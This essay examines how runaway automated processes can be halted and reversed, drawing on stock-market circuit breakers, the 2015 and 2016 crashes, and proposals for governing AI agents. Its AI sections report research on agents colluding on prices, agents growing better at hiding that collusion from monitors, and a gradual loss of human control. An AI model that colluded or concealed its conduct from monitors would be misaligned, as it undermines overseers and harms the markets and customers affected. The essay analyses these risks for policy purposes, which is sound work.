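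## What stops a runaway process, and when it cannot be undone

A five-second trading pause helped end the flash crash of 2010. People trying to take back control from automated companies or governments might have years to act, but switching everything off, even for a month, could achieve nothing. Whether they can recover depends on what they still have once the machines have stopped.

### What recovery requires

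To stop a runaway process and undo its effects, someone must have the authority to halt it and be willing to do so. They must act in time or have set up a safeguard that halts it automatically. People also need a fallback that does the essential work while the automated part is off, and the losses must be reversible.

Amazon's engineers had nearly all of this during the outage of October 2025, because Amazon owned the programs that caused it. The Spanish and Portuguese grid operators had no time to prevent the blackout of April 2025, but they still had the staff, equipment and authority to restart the grid. People can still have control of a system after a loss that nobody can reverse. The collision over Überlingen killed 71 people, but regulators could still change the rules for pilots.

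How quickly people must respond depends on how fast the process grows. If it doubles every d minutes and people take T minutes to respond, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before they act. A process that doubles every minute grows about a thousandfold in ten minutes. One that doubles every ten years grows by only about 40% while a parliament spends five years passing a law. But that same process grows eightfold if people take 30 years to agree that it is a problem.

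| What people need | After a market crash | After a slow shift of power |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Exchanges and regulators can stop trading | Governments may keep the legal right but depend on the systems they would have to stop |
| Time | Seconds or minutes, so the halt has to be automatic | Years, but people may not agree that anything is wrong |
| Fallback | Investors can wait, and exchanges can hold an auction | The necessary staff and skills may be gone |
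| Reversible losses | Exchanges can cancel some trades, and prices can recover | Those who gained power may refuse to give it back |

In a crash, people usually lack only the time to act, and an automatic halt gives them that time. A slow shift of power leaves them plenty of time but could take away everything else they need to stop it.

A government can also keep the legal authority to stop an automated system after using that authority no longer makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the system today would cost 1 unit and leaving it running would do 5 units of harm. As people come to rely on the system, the cost of stopping it rises by 20% a year, while the harm rises by 5%. After about 12 years, stopping the system would cost more than the harm it would prevent, so a sensible government would leave it running. A government could slow the rise in the cost of stopping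 by paying to keep a fallback working.

### How trading halts work

American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Other countries have copied the idea with different settings:

| Market | First halt | Second halt | Market closes for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 20% fall |
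| South Korea | 8% fall, 20 minutes | 15% fall, 20 minutes | 20% fall |
| China, January 2016 | 5% move, 15 minutes | None | 7% move |

A trading halt gives people time to check the news, raise money and decide whether a price is too low. It also stops automated traders from reacting to one another. In South Korea, a ten-minute auction follows the halt, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The exchange collects orders and executes them at a single price, so a trader gains little by being a fraction of a second faster.

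The American system had its hardest test in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus triggered four halts in eight trading days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Yet on three of the four days, shares closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on 16 March they ended 12% down. The halts gave traders time but did not stop the fall, and perhaps they should not have, since a pandemic was a good reason for shares to be worth less. The Federal Reserve also helped the market by cutting interest rates to nearly zero that month.

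Trading halts are still used regularly. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that South Korea's exchange stopped trading three minutes after the market opened on 6 November 2026, its tenth market-wide halt of the year. The country also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which briefly restricts trading by programs. On 28 July, sidecars took effect early in the morning, but the main index kept falling until it triggered a full halt.

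### Funds without reliable prices

After the flash crash, American regulators added trading pauses for individual securities. Trading stops for at least five minutes if the best offer to buy or sell stays at the edge of a price band for more than 15 seconds (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). For large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below a recent average price, widening to 10% in the first 15 minutes of trading.

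These pauses worked badly on 24 August 2015, after Asian markets fell overnight. The worst problems were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Large financial firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund is cheaper, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. To do this, they need to know what those shares are worth, and that morning dozens of them had stopped trading. According to ThinkAdvisor's *How Exchange Rules Can Ease Turbulent Markets* (2017), many firms then offered worse prices or withdrew, and some funds traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings. InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* describes one fund that fell below $50, although an analyst said its holdings were never worth less than $71. Exchanges halted trading in that fund ten times.

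The ICI, a trade association for investment funds, reports more than 1,300 trading halts that day. It adds that exchanges had no common procedure for reopening a security after a halt, which may have made prices swing further. Each halt protected one security as intended, but together the halts hid prices that traders needed to value other securities.

The pauses were only part of the cause. Trading in a security pauses only after its price moves sharply, so something else caused the first sharp moves. Of 1,569 funds, 302 paused. Gerig and Murphy found that a fund was far more likely to pause if trading in it had surged or if few offers to trade remained.

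The market-wide halt had a different problem, which was that it never triggered. According to a research note by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 index fell by 7.8%, enough for a halt, but the official index fell by only 5.2%. Many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index still used their prices from the previous Friday. Like Amazon's programs ten years later, the safeguard followed its rule but relied on old information. In this case the error may have done little harm, because the fund was back above its opening price within about five minutes of its low, and a halt would have lasted 15 minutes.

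### The halt that hurried sellers

China introduced its own market-wide trading halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. On 4 January, the first trading day, the main index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m. and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, so trading lasted only about a minute between the halt and the closure. The regulator suspended the system that evening. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a Bank of Finland institute, reports that the regulator thought the halts had made prices more volatile.

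Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it starts. Suppose an investor wants to sell shares gradually today, because selling them all at once would bring in 1% less. If a halt closes the market first, the investor will have to sell tomorrow at a price 4% lower. Selling at once is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. Each investor who sells early pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which raises that chance for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect. It works much like a bank run, and an aligned AI agent would have the same reason to sell early on its client's behalf.

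Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second Chinese data (*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*). As the index neared the level that would trigger a halt, sudden price jumps became more common, but ordinary volatility stayed about the same and a further fall became no more likely at any given moment. Investors wanted to trade more urgently, and the supply of offers did not grow to match. In a period without halts, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered one, its distance from that level made no significant difference. This is good evidence for the effect, although China's system lasted only four trading days.

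Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model that compares the same market with and without a halt. In the model, volatility rises sharply near the trigger. MIT Sloan reports that Chen wondered whether the halts of March 2020 had all been necessary during "a major fundamental shock". But research by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before those halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

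The March 2020 halts are a poor test of how traders react to an approaching halt. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, including one after a single second, so traders had little time to see them coming. The gap between thresholds may also matter. After the first halt, American prices had to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, while in China a further fall of two points closed the market for the day. A trading halt can therefore work well in one market but, in another, speed up the fall it is meant to stop.

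### Slack and variety

Other proposals would interrupt a runaway process earlier. Slack, such as a waiting period or a limit on how often an agent may act, makes one failure less likely to cause another. If each failure causes 0.99 others on average, the expected total is 100 failures. Slack that prevents a quarter of these further failures lowers the average to about 0.74 and the expected total to about four. But if each failure causes only 0.2 others, the same slack lowers the expected total from 1.25 to about 1.18, which may not be worth the delay.

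The best evidence that slack helps among AI traders is still Kohli's simulation, in which spreading out each trade reduced the worst selling. But slack also delays good decisions. A firm that waits alone may also lose business to one that doesn't. Market-wide halts avoid this disadvantage because they stop every trader at once. A waiting period for AI agents would probably also have to apply to everyone.

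Using different models makes it less likely that all of an organisation's AI agents fail together. Suppose a bank's 100 agents all use a model that makes a serious mistake on 1% of days, and every copy makes it at the same time. The bank then moves half of them to a different model that makes one on 3% of days. The expected number of mistakes rises from one a day to two, but if the models err independently, all 100 agents fail together on only 0.03% of days instead of 1%. The bank also has to check and pay for two models.

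Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. Using different models also helps little if the agents share a rule that makes them all sell, so Kohli's remedy of varying the rules may matter more.

### Testing agents in groups

Tests of single agents poorly predict how teams behave, so developers could test groups before releasing them. But choosing which groups to test is difficult, because ten models can form 45 pairs and 252 groups of five. The result can also depend on the agents' task and the order in which they speak.

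A company can test its own agents with one another, but it will not know how its competitors' agents work. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons. Some risks arise only from combining different companies' technologies, so they may not appear until a customer uses the combination.

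Stock exchanges offer a partial model. They test market-wide halts together four times a year, and the American working group recommended that the most important trading firms take part at least once a year. Each firm would have to confirm that it could receive the halt message and then send orders normally after the halt. A similar exercise for AI agents could check whether agents from different companies obey a common instruction to stop. It would take much less work than testing every combination of agents, though it would not reveal what might go wrong before the instruction came.

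### Rules and penalties for agents

People behave reasonably well in groups partly because they face fines, contracts and gossip. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose similar institutions for AI agents. Their "governance graph" sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how evidence is kept and reviewed. Monitors watch the agents as they work, and rewards and penalties make following the rules the agents' best option. Two of the three problems the paper addresses involve agents that pursue goals of their own. The third is "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that seem aligned individually come to collude.

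In the pricing market that Lee studied, monopoly prices earned each seller 0.20 a round instead of 0.08, an extra 0.12. If a monitor catches collusion one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than 1.2 to outweigh that gain. If the agents get better at hiding collusion and the monitor catches only one case in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 12, or 60 rounds of monopoly profit.

Large penalties hurt honest sellers who are wrongly accused. If the monitor also accuses an honest seller in one round out of a hundred, a penalty of 1.2 would cost that seller 0.012 a round on average, or 15% of its profit. A penalty of 12 would cost 0.12 a round, more than the seller earns. Penalties therefore work only if monitors are accurate, and collusion is hard to detect accurately when it may consist only of watching a competitor's prices. Still, outside enforcement did work in the experiment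 that Lee cites.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue for such rules with a story about 100 fishing boats. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other 10 carry on and return with a full catch, so next time fewer captains will want to turn back. Bariach and Law conclude that society should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning each kind of agent.

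The story supports having common rules, but it is weak evidence that aligned agents cause harm together, because ten of the boats ignored the warning. Bariach and Law also say that agents lack the norms, reputations and laws that restrain people. That is true of the agents themselves, but a company that owns an agent can still lose its reputation or lose a lawsuit.

Victims can sue only if there is someone to sue, however. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Eric Alston expects some harms to come from many agents that are each innocuous, and others from agents whose owners are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. He therefore proposes automated penalties, set up before any harm occurs. If 10,000 owners each deposited $100, for instance, victims could draw on $1 million without first finding a culprit. Such a fund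 would work better as insurance than as a deterrent, since an owner whose agent did nothing wrong would have no behaviour to change.

Someone also has to run these institutions. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli prefers to divide governing powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades, regulators investigated, and prosecutors later charged Sarao, and none of them had to control the whole market.

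### Laws about models and laws about markets

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", but uses the term differently from researchers who study interactions. In the Act, a systemic risk comes from the advanced capabilities of a general-purpose AI model and can spread widely through the products built on it. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

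These duties apply to one developer and one model at a time, though the code of practice that accompanies the Act asks developers to consider whether a model might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. If thousands of agents built on five companies' models caused a crash, each company could have assessed its own model properly, and the Act makes no company responsible for the combination.

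Reed and colleagues see a wider problem in British and European regulation. Regulators assume that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its work, but when a firm uses AI agents, the companies that built or adapted them have much of the necessary knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm mainly responsible, while giving its suppliers duties that match what they know and can prevent. But they also write that regulators face no difficulty when an AI system does what its user "wanted and expected". This overlooks cases like that of Braess's drivers, whose assistants would each find the fastest available route but together make every trip longer.

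Laws about particular activities can cover interactions better. European financial rules require trading firms to test their algorithms and exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent caused the move. Few other activities have a single place, like an exchange, where somebody can see all the transactions and stop them.

### Is ordinary regulation enough?

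The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think familiar methods can handle most of these dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Inventors may improve a technology quickly, but organisations take decades to rebuild their work around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. During that time, people can adapt audits, access limits, monitoring and fail-safes from other industries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a larger part of many jobs.

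Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo has been careful and has done better than rivals with worse safety records, while Uber sold its self-driving business two years after its test car killed a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate each industry separately and to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a small number of systems.

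The record of trading halts supports them. Regulators did not need to understand every trader, and they improved the rules after the crashes of 1987 and 2010. China abandoned its version after four trading days. Breeden's account of trading firms suggests that finance also fits their forecast of slow adoption in risky work.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption is already fast. Workers can use a chatbot long before their employers approve it, even in medicine and law. The group also expects AI to speed up both research and adoption, which would leave regulators much less time than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The two sides later agreed on some points, including that AI should not yet control critical systems.

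The self-driving car example is also less reassuring for slow losses of control. Everyone can see a crash, so a careless company loses customers and permits. But customers cannot see that a bank has lost the staff who could run it without AI, and they may prefer that bank because it is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor do take concentrated power and the erosion of democracy seriously. Resilience against those dangers would mean paying to keep a fallback and the people who can operate it, even in years when nobody needs them.

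Resilience also depends on learning from failure. American exchanges could revise their rules for halting trading after each bad day because they still had working markets, independent regulators and courts. If people lost those institutions, or the power to direct them, they could not learn from a failure by writing better rules.
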